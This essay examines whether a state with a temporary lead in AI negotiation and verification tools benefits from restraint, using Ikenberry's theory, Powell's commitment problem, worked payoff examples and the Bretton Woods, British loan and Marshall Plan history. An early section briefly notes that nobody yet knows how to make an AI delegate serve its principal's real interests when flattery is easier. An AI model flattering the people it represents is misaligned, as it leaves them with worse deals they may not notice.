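# Strategic restraint by a temporary leader: the post-1945 American order, the Baruch Plan and a lead in AI bargaining tools

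## What is a lead in AI bargaining tools, and why might its holder restrain itself?

Strategic restraint means that a leading state deliberately limits its own power to win other states' lasting consent. Scholars of international relations apply the idea mostly to the victors of great wars, who are far ahead of everyone else for some years and know that the gap will close. AI may create narrower leads. Suppose that two governments regularly negotiate over tariffs, export controls and weapons, and that one has better AI for negotiating. Its systems find packages of terms that neither delegation had thought of. They predict which concession the other side will make first, identify clauses in a draft that will cause trouble years later, and detect broken promises sooner. The rival's AI does the same things less well, and both governments expect it to catch up in about three years.

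Systems like these are AI bargaining and verification tools, which help a party find, negotiate, draft, arbitrate or monitor agreements. The better-equipped state has a temporary lead in them, an advantage that it and its rivals expect to shrink or vanish. It can spend the three years getting as much as possible out of every negotiation. It can also offer to bind itself in return for terms that will still hold once the lead is gone.

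### What the tools do and what they lack

Much of this technology exists only as a design. In the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, imagines what near-term systems could support. The instalment on bargaining, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, presents tools roughly in order from most to least achievable.

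In automated negotiation, each principal (a person or government) tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegate reads the background documents, asks the principal about any unclear preferences, and picks a strategy. The delegates then negotiate through a mediator system run by a neutral third party. The mediator can receive each side's secrets without passing them on, and it searches for a deal that both would accept.

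AI bargaining tools cannot make honesty the best strategy in every negotiation. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, no procedure can guarantee, without an outside subsidy, that both join willingly, both have reason to tell the truth and every worthwhile sale goes through. Forethought hopes for a weaker result, in which lying rarely helps, or gains little, or a party can't easily tell when it would help. People can already try automated negotiation where little is at stake (one suggested pilot is setting the office thermostat). High-stakes talks would need security that does not exist yet, and no one has worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests when flattery is easier.

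In *Project Deal* (2026), a real trial of AI delegates, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded on their behalf for a week, with no human stepping in. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards handed over the actual goods. The interviews took less than ten minutes each and gave the agents little to work from. One participant, for example, ended up buying the exact snowboard he already owned. A government's preferences are harder to extract because its ministries disagree with each other.

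AI arbitration would settle disputes that arise after a contract is signed. The contract would send them to an AI adjudicator, which would confirm its reading of the terms with the parties in advance. When a dispute began, it would collect documents and testimony, test the case from several viewpoints and explain its ruling. It might also release money from escrow automatically, and either side could pay to appeal to a human. Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of everything up to the ruling, but they lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and cannot yet prove that they are neutral.

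A narrow version is already in use. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and that its use is voluntary. According to AAA, a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises the draft and signs the award. Courts enforce awards of that kind. Two great powers in dispute would have no comparable court above them, so an AI ruling would bind them only as far as each chose to obey it.

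Forethought sketches a tool for finding loopholes, which it calls charter tech. The system would read a constitution, charter or treaty, model the incentives the text creates, look for ways to abuse the rules and suggest safer wording. Forethought warns that such a tool could do harm if only a few have it, because whoever can find a weakness can also use it. This may be the most lopsided advantage of all in treaty talks, because the side that sees a loophole can leave it in.

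Of these tools, confidential monitoring has the most to offer rivals and is the furthest from use. It would let organisation A prove something to organisation B without showing B its files. The two would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read all of A's data, request anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions to both, with an assessment of how far its access could be trusted. The operator would then delete the data. In a podcast for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspection, a version for weapons. Such an auditor might ease a deadlock that Chatham House describes, in which China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and training processes, while the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies,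 has no incentive to constrain them by treaty.

The auditor would have to be extremely reliable, though, even on data that A may have doctored, perhaps using A's own AI. Ambitious versions would also need hardware that both sides trust to run the agreed program without leaking anything. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits, and doubts that commercial incentives alone will be enough to fund the rest.

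Governments use AI mostly to prepare for talks that humans conduct. Slunkin, a former diplomat, writes in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, that diplomats use it to draft bilateral agreements, study their counterparts' biographies and stress-test their own arguments. Slunkin wants American negotiators to simulate how adversaries would respond to each proposal before treaty talks, and urges the State Department to help build "the world's most sophisticated AI models tailored to negotiation". ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a modest American effort still in testing, draws strategies from diplomatic records and oral histories. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) describes a model that looks for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire. Germany's foreign ministry uses AI to process documents and support negotiations, one of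 its officials said at a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026).

Russia also uses AI to prepare for negotiations. Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told reporters in November 2026 that a negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position better. He added that humans must always check the result. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported his remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). Since nobody has a monopoly on the idea, a lead would be in the quality of the tools.

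### What a better tool is worth at the table

Project Deal included a second experiment, which the company kept secret from participants until the end. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that, among Alibaba's Qwen models, those with more parameters got better deals as buyers and as sellers.

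Other results complicate this. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in none. Within one company's family of models, the stronger one tended to take the larger share of the gains, but this pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship, highly capable by other measures, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships. Patience, meaning how little the instructions told an agent to mind delay, explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. A state that can tolerate delay may well bargain as successfully as a state with better software.

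Knowing the other side's priorities does not always help a negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, a hundred times in each condition, with the conditions varying who received a ranked list of the other party's priorities. Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted did worse than sellers who did not. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the buyer's priorities, but they conceded what the buyer wanted without asking enough in return. The models were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, open models from 2025, and newer ones may bargain harder.

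This evidence comes from deals over second-hand goods, cars and supply contracts, so we can't infer much from it about how large an advantage a better tool would give in arms talks. It does make it plausible that a better tool can bring better terms, most clearly against a party whose own AI cannot tell a bad contract from a good one. The losing party may not find out that it got a worse deal.

### Exploit, ignore or trade

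A leader that exploits its edge gets what political scientists call returns to power, the gains from using a momentary advantage. The disadvantages come later, or perhaps sooner if the rival suspects what the leader is doing. A suspicious rival may refuse to sign anything complicated, or stall until its own tools improve.

Ignoring the lead means using the tools as they become available, with no policy about them. This earns the leader no credit for restraint. If people in Project Deal could not tell from their deals which model had represented them, a foreign ministry will struggle to tell whether the leader is holding back, and a cautious ministry will assume it is not.

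The remaining option is a trade, in which the leader gives up some of what its tools could win now to lock in terms that will still hold after its lead ends. It might let a neutral mediator run the talks, or share its loophole finder before anyone signs. Such a trade may be best made early, according to a related argument. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a summary of a Forethought paper, considers the United States and China while neither knows which of them would come out of the AI transition on top. It argues that both should prefer a guaranteed share of future power to the gamble, and that the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. It also warns that early deals let people commit to enormously consequential terms before they are wise enough to choose them.

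### The commitment problem

Two sides may fail to make a trade that would benefit both, usually because of the commitment problem, which arises when a party will later have reason to break the deal. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose dealings between the two states could yield 100 units of benefit a year for ten years, and the lead lasts for the first three. A leader that exploits its lead takes 70 a year and leaves the rival 10, while disputes and refused deals waste the other 20. From year four the two are equals and take 50 each. If they strike a bargain instead, the leader accepts 55 a year during its lead, leaving the rival 45, and in return gets 60 a year for the remaining seven years.

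| | Leader's ten-year total | Rival's ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 560 | 380 |
| Both keep the bargain | 585 | 415 |
| Rival breaks it in year four | 515 | 485 |

Both do better with the bargain than without it. But by year four the rival is an equal, and it can abandon the terms and take 50 a year instead of the agreed 40. The leader foresees that this would leave it with 515, compared with 560 from exploitation, so it decides to take its 70 from the first year, whatever it has signed. The rival can foresee that too, and it would be foolish to tell its secrets to a mediator or open its files to an auditor in return for a promise the leader already has reason to break. The rival's fear of exploitation and the leader's fear of later betrayal reinforce each other, so they end up with 560 and 380, wasting 60 units of benefit.

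They lack a credible commitment, a promise that others expect its maker to keep when the time comes. In the example, the rival's promise would become credible if the rival would lose more by breaking it than the 10 units a year it would gain. A party can also support its promise with a costly signal, an act by which an insincere party would lose too much. A leader sends such a signal when it gives its rival a working copy of its best negotiating model, because a leader that planned to exploit the rival would be handing over the tool it meant to use.

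AI verification tools help with only part of this. They could catch a party that cheats in secret, but the rival in the example breaks the deal openly, so no tool is needed to detect it. If the leader's AI is the best at checking compliance, the rival also has little reason to believe that the best available auditor is neutral, because the leader built it.

### Two American cases

The United States faced versions of this choice twice in the 1940s. With its allies, mainly in western Europe, it built economic and security institutions that limited its own freedom of action as well as theirs. The allies joined, and the political scientist G. John Ikenberry made this case central to a theory of strategic restraint. In 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of atomic energy.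 The Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, refused. The two cases are useful to compare because both involved the same leader at nearly the same time, with an advantage that was bound to shrink, but one offer went mainly to allies and the other to a rival. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the offers also differed in substance, with one concerning a trading system and the other a single, terribly destructive weapon.

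Neither case involved machines that negotiate, and most writing about AI leads, including finm's argument, concerns powerful AI in general. Applying the American record to bargaining tools is therefore an inference. The analogy could fail if a lead in bargaining tools is harder to see than a nuclear one. Everyone knew in 1946 who had the bomb, but a state with the weaker negotiating AI might sign a bad treaty and think it fair.

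## Why would a leader give up short-term gains for lasting rules?

A major war can leave one state suddenly far stronger than the rest, just when the old rules have collapsed and everybody expects new ones. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) calls this a windfall of power and asks what the winner will do with it. He compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, in which the leading states relied more and more on institutions, and argues that a winner may serve its own interests best by limiting how it uses its power.

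### From windfall to order

The winner can dominate the others, using its strength to win disputes over who gets what. It can abandon them to their quarrels and go home. Or it can try to transform its advantage into an order that the others accept and that outlasts the advantage. A state that expects to decline has good reason to prefer the third option. Domination works only while the state is strong enough to win each new dispute, but rules can keep favouring the state that wrote them after it weakens, provided the others still follow them.

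The weaker states have to agree to this, and they have reasons to hesitate. A state that ties itself to a much stronger one may end up taking its orders. It may also reorganise its defences around the stronger state, only for that state to leave. Ikenberry calls these the fears of domination and abandonment, and writes that European leaders had both about the United States in 1919. Easing both fears at once is hard, because the troops that show a leader will stay also give it the means to interfere.

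Limits on what a state can gain from its power address the fear of domination. Under a domestic constitution, a party that wins an election governs for some years but cannot outlaw the opposition, so the losers can accept defeat without risking everything. Ikenberry thinks rules between states can have a similar effect if they restrict what any member, including the strongest, can do with a momentary advantage. *Review by Alex Roland* (2003) quotes Ikenberry's maxim that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

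A binding institution is an organisation or treaty that limits what its members, including the leader, can later do. States that worry about a powerful neighbour usually form an alliance against it. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, describes the alternative of bringing the neighbour into a joint alliance where each side can influence the other's security policy. The leader loses some freedom of action but gains cooperation without having to force it.

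Weaker members also want voice opportunities, which are regular channels through which they can influence the leader's decisions. In Ikenberry's description of the United States, many of these channels run through its own political system. Several branches of government share each decision, the press and the opposition reveal what is being planned, and foreign governments keep representatives in Washington to argue for their interests. An ally that hears about a decision in advance and can argue against it has less to fear from American power. But it has no vote, so a determined leader can still go ahead despite its objections.

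All this depends on members staying in. Ikenberry describes institutions as "sticky" because the more that governments build around a set of rules, the more they would lose by replacing it. The prospect of that loss helps both sides, because it discourages the leader from abandoning the rules while it is strong and the others from doing so once they have caught up. But it takes years for members to have that much to lose, and the leader's temptation to exploit its position is strongest at the start, so something else has to reassure the weaker states in the meantime.

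Leaders prefer to bind others more tightly than themselves. By Ikenberry's own account, the United States tried after 1945 to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as possible, though it ended up accepting limits too. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) describes a "liberal bargain", in which the United States bound itself to its partners and consulted them, and they accepted its leadership. He pairs it with a "realist bargain", in which the United States traded protection and market access for their diplomatic, economic and logistical support. Allies who badly wanted protection might have accepted a much less restrained leader, so it is hard to tell from the record of 1945 to 1951 which bargain did more to win their agreement. Glaser (2019) argues that the core claim of Ikenberry's theory, that a leader can bind itself through institutions, is weak.

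### Who would sign, and why not wait?

According to Ikenberry, how far a leader can get with this strategy depends on the size of the power gap and whether the members are democracies.

A wide gap between the leader and other states makes restraint more likely. A leader that is far ahead can bear to give up short-term gains and has a lot to offer in return for lasting terms. Weaker states also have more to fear from such a leader, so they value limits on it more. A state that is only slightly ahead has little to trade. But this reason for restraint disappears if the leader is so far ahead that it never expects anyone to catch up, because it then has no future weakness to insure against.

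Ikenberry argues that democracies can make more believable promises because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and no single leader can easily reverse those decisions. He concedes that messy democratic politics can confuse foreign observers, but says that democracy produces steadier policy than autocracy over the long term. This reassurance could cover the early years, before the institution becomes hard to leave. However, it depends on the next election not bringing in a government that regards the institution as a bad deal.

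The three settlements fit the conditions moderately well. In 1815 Britain had the lead, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed because most of the states involved were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. The most visible example was Russia, where Tsar Alexander ran foreign policy on his own rather eccentric convictions. In 1919 more of the powers were democracies, and Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible. He blames its failure largely on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. In 1945 the gap in power was much wider and the main partners were democracies, and the resulting order was the most institutionalised of the three. Three cases are few, and the theory can explain 1919 only by adding Wilson's character. The theory also implies that a leader should expect less from binding institutions when dealing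 with an undemocratic rival than when dealing with democratic allies.

Ikenberry asks why weaker states that expect the leader to decline don't refuse to sign, wait until they are stronger, and get better terms. He answers that they would have to live through the years of greatest danger with no restraints on the leader and no assurance that it will stay. Those years are worse when the gap in power is wider, and he writes that European governments in 1945 were particularly eager for commitments. A weaker state's willingness to sign therefore depends on what it would suffer while it waited, so a country in ruins will sign sooner than one that is merely weaker than the leader.

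### Why rules can outlast the state that made them

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane asked why cooperation over trade and money had not collapsed even though American economic dominance had been fading for a decade. He used the concept of an international regime, meaning the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade.

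Keohane's central claim is that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. To create one, governments have to overcome their ignorance of each other's intentions and the difficulty of negotiating, which may take a dominant state or a sudden crisis. Once the regime is running, officials from different countries know each other, exchange information and can reach the next agreement more easily. Governments can't recover the effort they spent founding the regime, but it produced something useful that would take effort to rebuild. They may therefore keep a regime even when all of them would prefer somewhat different rules.

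Links between issues give governments another reason not to leave a regime. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers want import quotas on nuts and bolts, in breach of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Quotas might benefit the government if nuts and bolts were all that mattered. But it also wants foreign markets to open to its semiconductors, and its trading partners can retaliate there against the quotas. Even a government that has come to dislike an entire regime may stay in it, because leaving would damage its position in other regimes.

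A leader can still abandon the rules. For some years the United States followed monetary rules that restricted its freedom, and then it broke them unilaterally on August 15, 1971. Keohane reports that the trade and monetary regimes both weakened during the 1970s, although governments often looked for ways around the rules rather than openly violate them.

Ikenberry builds on this work but reads Keohane as holding that institutions matter most after hegemony, when they sustain cooperation that a dominant state no longer organises. Ikenberry argues that they matter just as much at the beginning of hegemony, because they let unequal states agree on how the strongest will use its power. For Keohane, institutions mainly supply information and reduce the incentive to cheat. Ikenberry thinks they are also a means of control, which the leader uses to lock in a favourable position and other states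 use to obtain limits on the leader.

A temporary leader needs both Keohane's and Ikenberry's accounts to be right. Keohane gives it reason to expect that rules will survive its decline, but says less about why weaker states would let it write rules that favour it. Ikenberry explains why they would agree, but the leader benefits only if the institutions last roughly as Keohane describes.

AI bargaining tools could weaken one of the reasons rules last, which is that they are hard to replace. Keohane remarks that if regimes took no effort or expense to build, governments would have little reason to build them, since they could wait for each problem to arise and then make an agreement to fit it. A plausible inference is that if AI makes a new treaty easy to negotiate, it also makes the old one easier to abandon. A leader that wanted to lock in terms would then have to rely on other deterrents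 to leaving, such as retaliation on other issues.

### How a deal can fail when nobody is mistaken

The commitment problem can make a bargain fail even when both sides know everything about each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) takes up the old puzzle of why states fight instead of settling. War destroys part of what they fight over, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Many explanations rely on ignorance, for instance about the other side's strength. Powell took ignorance out of his mathematical model of war and found that agreements could still break down.

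In his model, the parties divide a stream of benefits over time and cannot commit themselves to future divisions. Each can use its power to lock in a share of the stream, but doing so destroys part of it. The share each can lock in also changes over time. A party that is weak today but will be strong tomorrow has to offer its opponent at least as much as the opponent could get by using force now. It can hand over everything available today and promise more for later, but the promise is worth little, because once the party is strong it will not accept less than its new strength can secure. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, what it can give today and credibly promise for tomorrow is less than the opponent could get by force, so the opponent locks in its gains while it still can.

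According to Powell, a deal fails if the rising side's power to secure benefits grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is the amount that agreement saves, which equals everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure on its own.

In a simple version about territory, with very patient states, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. Here Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the territory's value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by 30 percentage points, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2, so the declining state attacks. If the rise is only 20 points, the left side is 0.16 and a peaceful deal is possible.

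Better information does not remove this obstacle, and sometimes it makes conflict more likely. In Powell's example, as the British government learned more about Hitler's aims before the Second World War, it became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. AI that predicts concessions or uncovers hidden preferences would help when bargains fail because the parties lack information, but would do little when they fail because power is shifting.

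The rising state could also reduce its own expected future power, so that the other side has nothing to fear. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it does not. States do sometimes create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes for this purpose, but doing the same with AI bargaining tools looks harder. A government can dismantle a weapons factory in front of inspectors, but it could hardly promise that its companies would remain worse at writing software for the next ten years.

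Ikenberry sees the prospect of decline as a reason for a leader to offer lasting rules, while Powell sees that it can be a reason to strike early. Which view is right in a given case depends on what the leader could seize during its lead, and on whether the rival would lose enough by breaking its word later to be deterred from doing so.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example that combines these considerations, a leader and a rival divide a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. They value a gain in year ten as much as one in year one. Without a deal, the leader gets 0.8 a year and the rival 0.2 while the lead lasts, and each gets 0.5 a year afterward. Competing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year throughout.

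If the lead lasts two years, the leader ends up with 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.6 and the rival with 2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.4 = 3.4. They waste the other 2 units on competition. A deal that ended the competition would save those 2 units, which makes restraint worthwhile for both. If the deal gives the leader the same share every year, both sides do at least as well as with no deal when that share is between 0.46 and 0.66.

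The simplest example is an even split. Compared with no deal, the leader gives up 0.2 in each of the two years of its lead and gains 0.1 in each of the next eight, for a total loss of 0.4 and a total gain of 0.8.

| Length of lead | Leader's total with no deal | Rival's total with no deal | Leader's share that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| Five years | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

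A longer lead lets the leader ask for a larger share, but it also makes the agreement harder to keep. Once the two sides are equal, the rival can get 0.4 a year by leaving and competing, so it gains by leaving whenever the leader's share exceeds 0.6. Without an exit cost, shares from 0.46 to 0.6 last after a two-year lead, but only those from 0.55 to 0.6 last after a five-year lead. With a seven-year lead, the leader would refuse anything below 0.61, so no fixed share lasts.

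Exit costs widen the range again. If the leader's share is 0.66, the rival would gain 0.06 a year by leaving in year three, or 0.48 over the remaining eight years. It would therefore stay if the exit cost were more than 0.48.

Now suppose the rival suspects that the leader may cheat and leave it with nothing for the whole ten years. At an even split, the rival gets 5 if the leader is honest, compared with 3.4 for certain if it refuses the deal. It should accept only if the chance of cheating is at most 32%, because 68% of 5 is 3.4. If the leader asks for 0.6, the rival gets only 4 from an honest leader and should accept only if the chance of cheating is at most 15%. A leader can therefore offset some distrust by asking for less.

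The length of the lead also matters. With a five-year lead, the rival's alternative is worth only 2.5, so it would accept a leader's share of 0.6 even if it put the chance of cheating at 37%. This agrees with Ikenberry's condition about the power gap, but it is not very reassuring, because the rival signs when its other options are so bad that it may accept a leader it hardly trusts.

The same numbers can measure the rival's temptation to wait. So far the rival has expected ten years of competition if it refuses a deal. If it instead expects an even split without competition as soon as it catches up, waiting out a two-year lead is worth 2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.2, and it will not accept a leader's share above 0.58. The leader can expect the same later settlement, so it wants at least 0.54. The range acceptable to both narrows from 0.2 wide to 0.04. With a five-year lead it runs from 0.60 to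 0.70, because the rival would have to endure more bad years before the even split. A rival that can count on a new, even bargain will also leave any deal that gives the leader more than half as soon as the two are equal. All the deals in these ranges do so, and they therefore need to make leaving worse for the rival than staying.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a fixed share. The two could instead agree that the leader gets 0.8 a year during its two-year lead and 0.5 a year afterwards, and stop competing. The leader would get 5.6 in total and the rival 4.4, and neither would gain by leaving at any point. If shares can change with power like this, the leader needs no lasting rules to end the waste. The case for rules is stronger when the parties cannot adjust terms every year, as with a treaty that sets up an inspectorate or a court.

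The example also assumes a patient leader. A government that looked only four years ahead would average two years at 0.7 and two at 0.4, so it would insist on a share of at least 0.55. The example omits outside threats, which might make an ally accept worse terms in return for protection, and domestic opponents, who might reject a deal that benefits the country as a whole. It also assumes that both sides know exactly when the lead will end, which no real government does.

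The most serious omission is the possibility that a lead becomes permanent. Suppose the leader could, only in the first year, make its two-year lead last for all ten. It would then get 0.7 a year, or 7 in all, and the rival would get 1. Both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 7.5 and the rival 2.5, but the rival can't credibly promise the leader that much. It can hand over the entire prize of 1 in year one. In year two it can credibly offer only 0.9, since it could secure 0.1 by leaving the deal, and from year three only 0.6 a year. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 4.8 = 6.7, which is less than 7, so the leader makes its lead permanent.

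Powell's condition gives the same result. If the leader lets its chance pass, the rival can secure 3.3 over the following nine years, which is 2.3 more than the 1 it would have had if the lead were permanent. That shift is larger than the surplus of 2, so the deal fails even though neither side is mistaken.

The deal would work if the rival stood to lose more than 0.3 by leaving, because that would cover the shortfall. But the rival would have to face that loss from the moment the leader gave up its chance, and institutions of the kind Ikenberry describes take years to make leaving that damaging.

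## What did the United States concede and secure in the order it built after 1945?

In a February 1948 memo, George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote that the United States had about half the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its people. He thought the real task was to find a pattern of relationships that would let the country keep this advantage. Ikenberry, who quotes the memo, takes Kennan to mean that Washington had to act cleverly enough not to provoke resistance. By then American officials had struck a bargain with weaker friendly states over money and were working on two more, over European recovery and defence.

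### Bretton Woods

In the 1930s the major powers had retreated into rival economic blocs, which American officials thought had helped to cause the war. In 1941 and 1942 the US and British treasuries drew up competing plans to prevent a repeat. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wanted a fund that countries would pay fixed subscriptions into and could borrow from when they ran short of foreign currency. The economist John Maynard Keynes, for the British Treasury, wanted a clearing union with its own currency, where countries that imported too much could run overdrafts. Those overdrafts could have reached about $26 billion, and Americans would have supplied most of the goods bought with them. White's fund came to about $5 billion, and no country had to contribute more than its subscription.

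The final design mostly followed White's plan. Boughton (2002) argues in *Why White, Not Keynes?* that American wealth was only part of the reason, because White also believed more strongly than Keynes in bringing many countries into the system. Keynes would have preferred to settle matters between London and Washington, but Boughton (2024) describes in *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* how White organised preparatory meetings with other governments. Sixteen countries met at Atlantic City in June 1944. In July, more than 700 delegates spent three weeks at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, where they agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

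Voting power in the Fund depended mostly on how much money each member subscribed. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945, in U.S. Statutes at Large) gave each member 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, which also set its subscription. The American quota was $2.75 billion and the British $1.3 billion. In June 1947 the United States had 31.46% of the votes and Britain 15.02%, according to the IMF's annual report. Changing the quotas or amending the articles took four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block either on its own, while Britain needed a partner such as France or China. The Americans could be outvoted on everyday decisions, which took a simple majority. The 250 basic votes helped small members, which White thought should have at least a tenth of the voting power. Panama, for example, had 0.01% of the quotas but 0.29% of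 the votes.

In return, Washington paid its subscription and accepted some limits on its conduct. It promised not to restrict payments for ordinary trade without the Fund's approval, and not to change the dollar's gold value without consulting the Fund. It also accepted a clause that could hurt its exporters. If the Fund could not meet demand for a currency, it could declare that currency scarce, and members could then limit their dealings in it. Everyone knew the dollar was the most likely candidate. The Fund never made such a declaration, even when Europe was desperately short of dollars.

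Britain and other members obtained room to run their own economies. A member could change its exchange rate by up to 10% without objection from the Fund. If it needed a larger change to correct a fundamental imbalance, the Fund could not refuse on the grounds that it disliked the member's social policies. Members could control capital flows and, for a transitional period, keep wartime restrictions on trade payments. They did not have to consult the Fund about these restrictions until it had operated for five years. Keynes wanted the headquarters in London, as EBSCO's *Bretton Woods Conference* notes, but the articles put it in the country with the largest quota.

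The United States gained a payments system built on the dollar. White believed that Congress would never ratify one built on an artificial currency, and a reviewer for the IMF thinks he was probably right. The dollar's position later let Washington spend and borrow abroad more freely than other governments could, which President de Gaulle of France complained about bitterly in the 1960s. Like any member, the United States could also refuse if the Fund asked to borrow more of its currency, and it could leave on the day the Fund received its written notice.

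### The British loan

Britain needed dollars before the Fund could help. In August 1945 the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, the programme that had supplied its allies during the war. Keynes went to Washington in September hoping for a gift of $5 billion to $6 billion, or at least an interest-free loan. On 6 December he secured a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable over fifty years. The Federal Reserve's internal account of the talks shows that the American side was divided over the sum. The State and Commerce Departments were willing to lend $3.85 billion, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted to stop at $3.5 billion, and President Truman chose a figure in between.

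The British did better on the details. They won a five-year grace period and a waiver of interest in bad years. The Americans wanted to tie the waiver to a precise measure of Britain's reserves, but after long argument they left that part of the test to Britain's judgement. The Americans also failed to cap what Britain could pay its other creditors, although the Federal Reserve fought hard for a limit.

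The Americans insisted, as a condition of the loan, that Britain make the pound convertible, so that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could exchange them for dollars. At Bretton Woods Britain had obtained at least five years before it had to discuss its currency restrictions, but the loan agreement required convertibility within one year of taking effect. American negotiators said that Congress would reject the loan otherwise. The British protested until the morning of the public announcement and then gave in, though they did get the deadline postponed. U.S. State Department records show that the Americans first asked for June 1946, then accepted the end of that year, and finally settled on one year after the agreement took effect. It did not take effect until July 1946, so Britain had until 15 July 1947.

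Some British officials and ministers wanted to refuse the loan and wait, confident that the Americans would improve their offer. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, credits Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin with persuading the Cabinet to accept. Bevin wanted above all to stay close to the United States. Britain thus faced the choice between signing and waiting that Ikenberry's theory describes.

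Convertibility lasted 37 days. Britain owed foreign holders about £3.5 billion, mostly from the war. At the official exchange rate, that was nearly four times the American loan. Britain had promised to convert only newly earned pounds, but holders had strong reason to exchange pounds for dollars while they could. *Sterling's Post-War Role and Lessons from the 1947 Convertibility Crisis* (Naef, 2022) reports that Britain drew $600 million of the loan in those weeks and lost all of it. The government suspended convertibility when the Bank of England had to start selling gold as well.

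The Cabinet confirmed the decision on 17 August and planned to tell Washington without consulting it. A confidential memo by Knapp (1947), a Federal Reserve official, describes what happened next. Treasury Secretary John Snyder asked for a short delay so that lawyers could fit the suspension into a clause allowing exemptions "in exceptional cases". The Americans then told Britain it could either sign an agreed exchange of letters and voluntarily stop drawing on the loan, or act alone and lose even the money it had already requested. London signed, and both governments avoided calling the suspension a breach.

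Britain broke its word because it was too weak to keep it, whereas in models of the commitment problem a party does so because it has grown stronger. The Americans had set terms that suited their exporters and their Congress. They still held part of the loan, but that leverage could not make the policy work.

### The Marshall Plan

In a speech on 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall offered Europe help with recovery if the Europeans would draw up a programme together. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* calls the failure of convertibility a major reason why Washington gave this aid directly rather than through the Fund and the Bank. That failure can explain only part of the decision, because Marshall spoke almost six weeks before the pound became convertible. Officials already feared that economic collapse in western Europe could bring communists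 to power. A CIA study that year named such a collapse as the greatest danger to American security.

Sixteen governments met in Paris in July. The Soviet Union refused to take part and kept its neighbours out. The participants' first estimates added up to about $29 billion over four years. American officials called this far too much, and in their September report the governments asked for about $22 billion. Truman asked Congress for $17 billion. The law he signed on 3 April 1948 authorised $5.3 billion for the first year and left funding for later years to future votes. By 1952 the United States had provided about $13 billion, mostly as grants, and Britain received the most.

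The aid came with conditions. Each government signed an agreement with Washington promising to stabilise its currency, balance its budget and reduce barriers to trade. When it received American goods as a grant, it had to deposit their value in its own currency in a special account, and it needed American approval to spend most of that money. The United States kept 5% for its own use, for instance to buy raw materials. Congress also required American ships to carry at least half of the goods, and the administration could stop aid to a country that broke its agreement. Since Congress voted the money a year at a time, no European government could count on the whole sum.

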